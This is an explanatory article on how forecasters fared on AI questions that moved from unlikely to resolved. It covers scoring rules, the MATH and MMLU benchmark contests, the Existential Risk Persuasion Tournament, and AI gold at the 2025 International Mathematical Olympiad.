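# How forecasters fared on AI questions that jumped from unlikely to resolved

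## How AI questions are forecast and scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually give the probability of a specific event, such as an AI system reaching a certain score on a test or proving a certain theorem before a certain date. Some of these events have happened while the forecasters still thought them very unlikely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked 169 people a long list of questions, including when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the subject experts in the group had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%. The superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting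 tournaments (mostly on geopolitics), had given it 2.3%.

A jump is a question whose last forecast before the outcome became known was below 20%, and whose event then happened. The record skips the middle range, from 20% to 80%, and goes straight to certainty. The cutoffs are a convention, since 19% and 21% are practically the same forecast. The last forecast may be years old, depending on where it came from.

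### Who makes the forecasts

Some forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, such as the one the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. They got responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those they contacted. They offered each respondent $50, regardless of whether the answers later turned out right. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the payment was meant to raise the response rate and so reduce the bias that comes from some kinds of people not replying.

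A survey answer is a one-off forecast that respondents give once, or within a closed period, and never revise. Repeating the survey does not change this much, because most respondents are new each time. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), puts the number of repeat respondents in 2022 at 45 out of 740. The 2022 group also expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, so they had evidently not looked into the question. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

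Anyone with an account can answer questions on a forecasting platform. Metaculus, which has thousands of questions, scores its users and publishes their rankings, but it pays money only in tournaments with a prize pool. Forecasts are live, meaning users can change them until the question closes. The site's headline figure is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones.

A Metaculus forecast stands until its author changes or withdraws it, so a stale forecast, an old one that its author has not revisited, can keep counting in the average. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* announced a button for confirming an old forecast and a way to sort one's forecasts by age to find those that need attention.

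Betting markets use real or play money instead of points. Traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum if the event happens. If a share pays $1 and trades at 12 cents, the market's probability is about 12%, and anyone who thinks that is too low can expect to profit by buying. The price can keep changing for as long as people trade. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses a play currency called mana. According to the notes on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, every user starts with 1,000 mana for free, and users can't exchange mana for cash.

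AI questions have so far drawn little attention on real-money prediction markets. An analysis in Asterisk (2026), by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, found that about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi goes on sport, and over 80% on Polymarket goes on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. There were dozens of AI markets, and a typical one was about which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Heavier trading was associated with better accuracy in markets that ran for 90 days or more, but the analysis found no significant relationship in shorter ones. The price on a thinly traded AI question may reflect the opinions of only a handful of people.

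Superforecasters usually forecast in tournaments. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes these as contests where people make repeated forecasts on many events over a set period, and an objective scoring rule picks the winners. The 2022 exercise with the Olympiad question, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, was a variation on this. It ran for four months, and *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that it rewarded participants both for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so the 2.3% forecast was nearly three years old when the event happened, and it does not show what the same people would have said in June 2025.

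The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, which answers a new batch of questions in each wave. This is closer to a live forecast, but still not very close, because the panel did not return to any question from its first wave until wave 8, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Three forms of question

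In the simplest type of question, a forecaster gives a single probability that an event will happen before a deadline, such as 1 January 2030. The question resolves yes if the event happens in time and no otherwise.

Another type of question asks when an event will happen. The forecaster gives a spread of dates, which reports tend to summarize by the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. In their survey of researchers, Grace and colleagues built these spreads from three points per person. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the event to reach probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how probable the event was within fixed numbers of years. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

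The two versions should give the same forecast, but they do not. The median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. A survey's median date therefore depends partly on how the question is asked, and nobody knows which version is more accurate.

A median date leaves a 50% chance that the event happens earlier, though it is easy to misread as "not before then". Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) concerns a famous set of mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, but the same forecast gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 1 January 2030. Spread evenly over the remaining three and a half years, that is between 7% and 8% a year.

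The share for next year can be far larger than that. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks there is a 40% chance that present methods are good enough, in which case a solution will come within a year. If they aren't, the problem needs a new idea, and she thinks there is a one-in-six chance of that arriving by the end of 2035. Her probability of a solution by the end of 2035 is then 40% plus a sixth of the remaining 60%, or 50%. Her median date is therefore 2035, even though she thinks a solution is 40% likely next year.

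A forecast date alone doesn't show whether an event counts as a jump. After an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Deciding whether that was a jump requires knowing the probability for some near deadline. The choice of deadline also matters, because almost any event without a fixed date is improbable for the coming week. A deadline that forecasters had in front of them beforehand, such as the end of a year, is a fairer test than one picked afterwards.

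The remaining type of question has a number as its answer. For AI, this is often the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, by a certain date. The forecaster again gives a spread. Suppose its median is 60% correct and it leaves a 5% chance of 80% or more. If the best system then scores 80%, the question counts as a jump because the forecast probability of a score that high was 5%. These jumps call for caution because the result itself sets the threshold. Even a forecaster whose spreads are exactly right will see one result in five land in the top fifth of the spread.

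### When a question resolves

Resolution is the official decision on whether a question's event happened, made under rules that its authors set in advance. Metaculus compares these rules to a legal contract and tries to follow their wording. It resolves a question as ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the rules don't cover them. Nobody gets a score in either case.

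Whether a question counts as a jump from unlikely to resolved depends heavily on its wording. Traders on Manifold put the chance at 3% for *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* A proof did arrive before 2027, but it came from a mathematician at Anthropic, a rival company, so this question doesn't count as a jump.

A question can resolve years after the achievement itself, sometimes only because the decision comes late. The rules of that same Manifold market count the day a proof becomes public, but allow the end date to move until the proof's validity is settled. Metaculus treats most "when" questions similarly and may award points long after the date that counts.

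Other questions include the delay in the event being forecast. The Millennium question on Metaculus requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Journal referees can take years over a long proof. By contrast, independent mathematicians verified the Riemann proof by computer one day after its release, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Prize committees are slower still. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* left the validity of any proof to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes. A fact-check page, plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, puts the prize two years after publication. A median of 2035 for a published proof therefore implies an earlier median for the proof itself.

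The same gap is why the definition of a jump uses the last forecast before the outcome became known. Forecasters can move to 99% once the news is out if the question is still open, so using the last forecast before the official resolution would make nearly every jump look like a success.

### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Even a calibrated forecaster will therefore see some unlikely events happen, so a single jump cannot show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Testing calibration takes many questions, especially at low probabilities. At 2%, fifty questions should produce one event on average. Manifold reports that its prices are on average within 4 percentage points of the true frequency.

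Forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. If 30% of a platform's questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 30% to every question is calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Scoring rules address this by penalizing each forecast for its distance from the outcome. The Brier score is (p − outcome)², where p is the probability given to the event and the outcome is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is −ln p, where p is the probability given to whatever actually happened. Lower is better for both, but Metaculus omits the log score's minus sign, so higher is better there.

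Both rules are proper, meaning forecasters get their best score on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a plausible rule that lacks this property, in which the score equals the probability a forecaster put on the actual result. For the question of whether a fair die will show a six, an honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average under that rule, but an answer of 5% earns 0.80. Under the log score, the honest answer earns the better average.

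The two proper rules differ in how hard they punish a jump:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the event happens, the Brier score penalizes a 2% forecast about 19% more than a 10% forecast, while the log score penalizes it 70% more. The Brier penalty is at most 1, but the log penalty has no upper limit and is infinite for a forecast of 0% on something that then happens. Metaculus avoids this by accepting no forecast below 0.1%, which limits the penalty to 6.9.

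If the event does not happen, a forecast of 2% scores better than one of 10% by only 0.0096 on the Brier score. The forecaster at 2% needs about sixteen such outcomes to make up for one event that does happen, or about nineteen under the log score. A forecast of 2% therefore scores better on average only if fewer than roughly one in twenty events of that kind happen.

*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, an older analysis, found that Metaculus's community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.127 on yes-or-no questions of all kinds and 0.210 on those about AI. The AI forecasts were only a little better than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, although Alexander points out that the AI questions may have been harder.

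A proper rule also does less to encourage honest forecasts if the prizes do not follow the scores. Witkowski et al. (2021) observe in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most real contests pay only the top-ranked forecasters. A forecaster who needs to finish first may do better with a bold guess than with an honest one. Metaculus instead divides its tournament money according to the square of each forecaster's total score relative to the others.

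Metaculus also averages a forecaster's score over the whole period a question is scheduled to stay open and, if the question resolves early, counts the remaining time as zeros. This keeps people from gaming questions that can only resolve early in one direction, but it also shrinks scores, good or bad, when a very long question resolves early. The Millennium question opened in October 2024 and closes in 2070, so if it resolved at the end of 2028, more than nine-tenths of the period in every forecaster's average would count as zeros.

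## The MATH and MMLU benchmarks, 2021 to 2024

MATH and MMLU are benchmarks for language models. In 2021 both looked hard, and some people thought MATH was out of reach. Both are now saturated, meaning the best scores are close to the maximum. By the end of 2024 the top score on MATH was 94.8%, and leading models scored above 90% on MMLU.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released MATH in early 2021. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 240*, describes the benchmark as 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. A model has to produce each answer rather than pick one from a list. The best model at the time got about 7% right. The researchers found that larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, and concluded that if this trend continued, substantial progress would take new algorithms and not just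 more scale. Clark listed four earlier language benchmarks that new models had quickly beaten, and presented MATH as an area where scaling up didn't help. At least one person told the Berkeley group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, tests knowledge of 57 subjects with multiple-choice questions from high-school, college and professional exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

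### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who led the Berkeley group, started a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and two for computer vision. Of the vision benchmarks, Something Something v2 tests whether a system recognizes what is happening in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it still classifies pictures correctly after someone has altered them to fool it.

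Entries stayed open until the end of September 2021, nine months before the first deadline (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years and 60 to 70 participants. That averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per question, although the later years paid more.

For MATH, the forecasters expected accuracy of 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. These high numbers surprised Steinhardt, who took 90% as the level of a human expert and thought most people would get less than half of the problems right. When the forecasts came in, he wrote that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%, but he assumed the forecasters were right.

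They were all too low. These were the results for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual score | Forecasters' 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Result above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Result above it |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Result inside it |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Result inside it |

A 90% interval normally leaves 5% on each side, so the forecasters had given scores this high on MATH and MMLU less than about a 5% chance, and both count as jumps. The usual caution applies because the thresholds come from the results themselves, but chance doesn't explain the misses very well. If four 90% intervals are well calibrated and independent, two or more will miss only about 5% of the time.

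The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google released it on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, though Steinhardt had heard that the timing was a coincidence. If Google had released it a day later, the 2022 question would have resolved at a lower score, but Minerva's score would then have exceeded the 2023 forecast of 21%. The score was within two percentage points of the forecast for mid-2025.

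### Were the forecasters just bad?

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless or unskilled. Twenty dollars a question pays for little research. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, which may have made forecasters look more certain than they were.

He still thought the MATH result was surprising, and there is decent evidence for this. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, had published his own forecasts, and the MATH score was even further out in his distribution than in the group's. Lifland replied in the comments that he had not reached the interface's limit on that question. With a more flexible interface he would probably have put more weight on high scores, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. He was less sure about MMLU, giving a 40% chance that a better interface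 would have brought the result inside his 90% interval, and he thought the same might be true of the whole crowd. The MMLU miss is therefore weaker evidence than the MATH miss.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group he chose for its forecasting track record and interest in AI. Their software let them enter a distribution of any shape. They put about a 25% chance on a MATH score above 50.3% in 2026. AI reached that level in 2022, and they would presumably have given it a much lower chance for that year.

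One commenter argued that the forecasters should have been less certain. Researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH when the contest opened, so nobody knew much about how hard it would be for other methods. The commenter also pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. On MATH it rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in a little over a year. The commenter thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted to having the benefit of hindsight. One earlier benchmark is also weak evidence for a base rate, and the commenter didn't count the benchmarks that barely moved in their first year.

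Steinhardt concluded that AI had progressed faster than skilled forecasters expected, and that the typical machine-learning researcher would probably have done worse. He had no recorded forecasts from researchers, so he based the judgment about them on his own remarks from 2021, which were more cautious than the contest's forecasts, and on his impression that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. He also noted that the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast measured robustness to attack, and he worried that safety was advancing more slowly than capability.

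### The second year

Some forecasts for June 2023 were much better. Steinhardt published his own forecasts and reasoning on 17 July 2022, and Metaculus users forecast the same two scores. The best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with further training on mathematics. GPT-4 itself set the MMLU record at 86.4%. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus forecasts were similar but slightly higher, and Steinhardt judged them a little better than his own.

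His reasoning for MATH was mostly a list of ways to improve on Minerva. Minerva chose among its many attempts at a problem by majority vote, and he thought a better method could easily add 8 percentage points. He estimated that training on more data would add about 5 points, and that better prompts for getting a model to write out its steps would add 3 to 5. Altogether he found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 19. His median forecast implied an even larger gain, so it must have allowed for more than his list did.

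Looking back, he thought he had found most of the right factors but had forgotten that the next models would train on more data as well as being larger. He attributed about 8 points of the gain to OpenAI's researchers training the model on its own correct solutions. They did this for convenience, to get the layout they wanted, but it probably made the model better at mathematics too. The better method of choosing among attempts also arrived and raised scores by about 10 points, but it didn't count because it used data that the benchmark's rules don't allow.

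The Hypermind crowd did well on MATH and badly on MMLU. Their forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, four weeks after Steinhardt's, so they had more information than he did, including his published reasoning. In July he had pointed out that their median for MMLU was 72.5%, while combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74.2%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, far outside their distribution. A participant suspected that the traders were less informed than those elsewhere, and that the site's display of current scores had pulled their forecasts down. They also asked whether stale forecasts from 2021 still counted in the average.

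Hypermind forecasters had considered GPT-4's MMLU score unlikely, while Metaculus forecasters had not, although the benchmark and deadline were the same. MATH results had surprised forecasters more than MMLU results in 2022, but they surprised forecasters on neither platform in 2023, because those who had seen one large gain allowed for another.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, cites Steinhardt's contests as showing that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, with results in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Steinhardt wrote those words about the Hypermind forecasts for 2022, when his evidence about experts was anecdotal. The review omits that by 2023 he thought experts who made formal forecasts had done fairly well.

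### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The experts he meant took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament focused on the chance of human extinction or a global catastrophe, but it included shorter-term questions that could show who was forecasting well. Participants were either superforecasters or subject experts. One group had 80 members and the other 89, but published accounts differ on which was which.

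*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the forecasting process. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. The two sides debated the questions again before submitting new forecasts.

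For questions about 2024 and 2030, the organizers promised prizes for accuracy once those dates had passed. A prize awarded after 2100 would come too late to motivate forecasters, so for questions about that year the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

The tournament began just as Minerva appeared with a MATH score of 50.3%. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, so in effect they almost ruled out a further gain of five points in two years. Steinhardt thought they had failed to anticipate Minerva, and that some may have run out of time. The experts' early forecasts were much higher, but he noted that they may simply have heard about Minerva sooner.

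The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably by the final stage. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest in their written reasons, comparing the 12.7% forecast with the 50.3% result, and took it as a warning against underestimating future progress. Another forecaster, who took part in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest, later said they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

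### What the XPT forecasters got right and wrong

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Three of them concerned language-model benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these probabilities for what happened:

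| Benchmark | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts' probabilities were in the middle range on all three benchmarks. The superforecasters' were below it on MATH and MMLU and only just inside it on QuALITY. On MATH, the experts' 21.4% was also close to the 20% cutoff, so its distance from the superforecasters' 9.3% matters more than which side of the cutoff each number falls on. Both groups gave even lower probabilities to AI winning gold at the mathematical Olympiad.

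The institute's summary calls the percentages probabilities of "the achieved outcomes", which could mean the chance of reaching the actual score or higher, or the chance of landing in some band around it. If they refer to a band, these may not have been jumps, because even a very good forecast can give a narrow band a low probability. A superforecaster who put 9.3% on a band might have put well over 20% on that score or better.

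The experts' distribution for MATH, which had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%, offers a rough check. If 21.4% is the chance they gave to the actual score or higher, that score should be somewhere in the high 80s. That is plausible for some point in 2024, which favors the "or higher" reading without proving it. But the score reached 94.8% by the end of the year, and the experts gave only about a 5% chance to a score that high or higher. If the "or higher" reading is right, the XPT question must therefore have had an earlier deadline or stricter rules than one that ran to the end of December.

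A forecaster who judged the models correctly could still have lost points on MATH by misjudging which results would count. In August 2023 a paper reported a MATH score of 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could write and run code. A contributor who had helped collect MATH's human scores objected that the problems come from contests that ban calculators. With a short script, a model can try a thousand possible answers and keep the one that works. Others replied that the Metaculus question did not rule out running code.

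The XPT forecasts were also old by the time the questions resolved, since they predated the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. By August 2023 the Metaculus medians for 2024 were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. Metaculus users then gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. They gave 15% and 30% chances that the scores would exceed the experts' 95th percentiles. If the superforecasters and experts had been calibrated, these chances should have been around 5%, although the Metaculus users had an extra year of news to go on.

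The live forecasts kept up with the results after that. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best result by the start of 2025. The community's final forecast was 95%, and the question resolved at 94.8%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because users could revise their answers as new scores came out, but it does show that people who kept following the benchmark were not surprised at the end.

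### Accuracy on other subjects

In 2023, before most of the XPT results were in, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's experts, its superforecasters and the Hypermind crowd. He had expected the experts to do worse. He suggested that people who choose to record forecasts may be better forecasters than their colleagues, and that people think harder about a formal question with some money attached than they do in casual conversation. He also warned that his own good result was based on two questions.

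The experts' advantage did not hold across the whole tournament. On the 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a comparison sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

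The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes a year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields. They may have understood AI better, but general optimism about technology would have produced the same pattern.

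Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the institute found that individual forecasters could not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Even the combined forecast did not beat extending the trend. These methods did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. MATH and MMLU scores were changing quickly, so the good overall record of "no change" forecasts doesn't justify using one for an AI benchmark.

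## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025

Of the XPT's four AI questions with known outcomes, the one about the International Mathematical Olympiad got the lowest probabilities. Nobody updated those forecasts, but the event also has an unusually long record of live forecasts, which people kept revising from 2021 until the week of the result.

### The contest and the result

Each country sends up to six secondary-school students, who work alone. They are given three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Graders mark each written proof from 0 to 7, so the maximum score is 42. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its article *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) that four complete solutions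 were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years and that five were needed in the other seven.

The 2025 contest was on 15 and 16 July, and a gold medal required 35 points. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 by solving the first five problems. Google DeepMind announced two days later that a version of its Gemini model had solved the same five problems for the same score. OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, as quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Google's model also worked without tools, but Google had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints.

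The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs, and its president confirmed the score. OpenAI did not take part officially and had three former medalists grade each proof, requiring them to agree on the score. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) includes a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao about comparing such results, because a contestant's chances change a great deal with extra time, with many attempts from which someone picks the best, or with a team leader who quietly withdraws if nothing works. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported score unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest. His warning is a good reason not to rank the two models, but it casts less doubt on whether AI reached the gold standard, since official graders certified Google's result.

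The choice of problems helped the two models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated five of the six problems at 25 or below and the other at 50, which is extremely hard. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. Easy problems also raise the threshold for gold, because human contestants do better on them, and both models scored exactly the minimum. Even so, a year with two hard combinatorics problems would probably have suited them much less. Forecasters could not have known in advance which mix of problems the 2025 olympiad would have.

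### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Metaculus opened its question about an olympiad gold medal in March 2021. In July of that year the median date was 2043.

In November 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how predictable AI progress would be. Christiano thought people had a clear enough picture of the future to be surprised by some developments, while Yudkowsky thought it was harder to predict. They looked for events to which they gave different odds, and one was an AI winning gold at the olympiad. Christiano first thought this was much more than five years away and gave it less than a 4% chance by the end of 2025. He raised this to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on the question, said at least 16%.

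In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded both forecasts and explained why he had raised his estimate. Some olympiad problems are hard for students but nearly mechanical for a computer, including much of the geometry and many inequalities. In a lucky year, a program could solve enough of these to win gold without being able to solve the hard problems. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

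One commenter, who had served on the jury of another elite mathematics contest, thought even Christiano's revised forecast gave the two events probabilities that were too close. The commenter thought computers could probably already solve most olympiad geometry problems once someone had translated them into algebra, and gave better than even odds that AI could solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024. After that, gold would take only one or two more problems of medium difficulty.

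AI systems won gold, which Christiano had given an 8% chance, but did not solve the hardest problem, which he had given 4%. He had defined the hardest problem as problem 6 in most years, but problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's system solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025, neither company's system solved problem 6.

Christiano also calculated how much credit each of them should get. Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold medal would give Yudkowsky one bit of evidence in his favor. Without a gold medal, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. An observer who had trusted the two equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight after a gold medal. One commenter objected that this was far too large a change for a question neither had studied closely, and Christiano mostly agreed.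 Taken at face value, both forecasts count as jumps, since even 16% is low, though Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%.

The XPT forecasts, 2.3% from superforecasters and 8.6% from subject experts, came later in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked participants in which year AI would win gold. If those figures are for 2025 alone, both groups gave a somewhat higher probability to gold in or before 2025. The difference could matter in judging the experts' forecast, but the superforecasters' forecast would still have been very low.

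The Metaculus median forecast moved from 2043 to 2029 between July 2021 and July 2022. OpenAI published work on formal proofs of olympiad problems during that year, and Google released Minerva near the end of it, which may have contributed to the change. The 2029 median does not show what probability forecasters gave to 2025.

### The live forecasts, 2022 to 2025

A reader of Christiano's post set up a Manifold market on the same disagreement. In its early days, one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%. The trader thought this was a bargain but complained that the bet would lock up the money for years. Anyone else who thought the price was too high had the same reason not to bet against it, so these early prices are weak evidence of what people believed. Still, the market was at 40% in the same year that superforecasters said 2.3%.

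Some individuals were more confident. Mikhail Samin, who works on AI risk, later said he had bet in 2023 that AI was more than 70% likely to win gold by 2027. The median Metaculus forecast in July 2023 was 2028.

The biggest news before the event came in July 2024. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024) reported on a DeepMind program that could generate complex proofs. DeepMind's two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six problems for 28 points. Both were specialized systems that wrote proofs in formal languages, which a computer can check step by step. Willison recounts that people first had to translate the problems by hand, and that the systems took up to three days on some of them.

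On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the price rose by about 20 percentage points after an article revealed the result early and was then retracted, and by about 30 points after the official announcement. A comment from around 25 July 2024 gives the price as 69%. No price from just before the news is documented, and subtracting the two rises from 69% would not give a reliable estimate because the price could have moved in between.

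In July 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for an AI winning gold was 2026. By October, the question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* had a median of July 2026 and a lower quartile of March 2025. Its 281 forecasters therefore put the chance of gold by July 2025 between 25% and 50%, even though only open-source systems counted.

A second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest. Saved copies of its page show the price falling in the months before the contest. Each date below is the latest that copy could be from. The order of the copies is more certain, because the number of people who have traded in a market only goes up.

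| Copy saved by | People who had traded | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Date unknown (Manifold) | 142 | 69% |
| Late May 2025 (Manifold) | 206 | 51% |
| 1 July 2025 (Manifold) | 294 | 44% |
| 9 July 2025 (Manifold) | 318 | 38% |

AI was getting better at this kind of mathematics while the price fell. No model did well at first on the March 2025 US national olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO. In May, Google announced that Gemini Deep Think, which it had not yet released, had solved a fairly hard problem from that contest. One trader said the price was low because people put a lot of weight on the chance that no company would bother to try.

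That worry was reasonable, because Google had published very little about AlphaProof since 2024 and had not shown results from the other big contests. Shortly before the olympiad, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result at all. Traders at 38% who accepted that estimate could have given a release at most about a 54% chance, since 0.54 × 0.70 is 0.38. Time limits may explain some of the gap between 38% and 70%, because the market required an AI to keep to the students' hours and Epoch AI didn't think this mattered much.

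After the contest, the project MathArena tested publicly available models on the new problems. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 31%, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%. A trader who commented when the gold result came out said the odds had fallen from 50% a week earlier to about 26%, and attributed the drop to a lack of news about anyone trying. Another trader remembered buying at "something like 20%" but gave no date. No documented price exists for the last hours before OpenAI's announcement, so the market may have dipped below 20% for a while. After the announcement, the price jumped to 93%.

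MathArena's results were only weak evidence against gold, because the companies were likely to enter models they hadn't released. MathArena had also noted that some of Gemini's proofs failed on relatively minor logical points and that models could soon improve on these. Still, an outsider would have struggled to predict gold. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company's result relied on recently developed techniques and surprised even many of its own researchers.

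The kind of system that won was more surprising than the medal. Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's forecast shortly before the contest, expected any gold to come from AlphaProof, and gave it a 70% chance. He gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a creative solution to any problem. Both companies' language models solved problem 3. That problem was unusually easy for its position, and more than 15% of the human contestants solved it, the highest share for a problem 3 in ten years. Burnham said afterwards that he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

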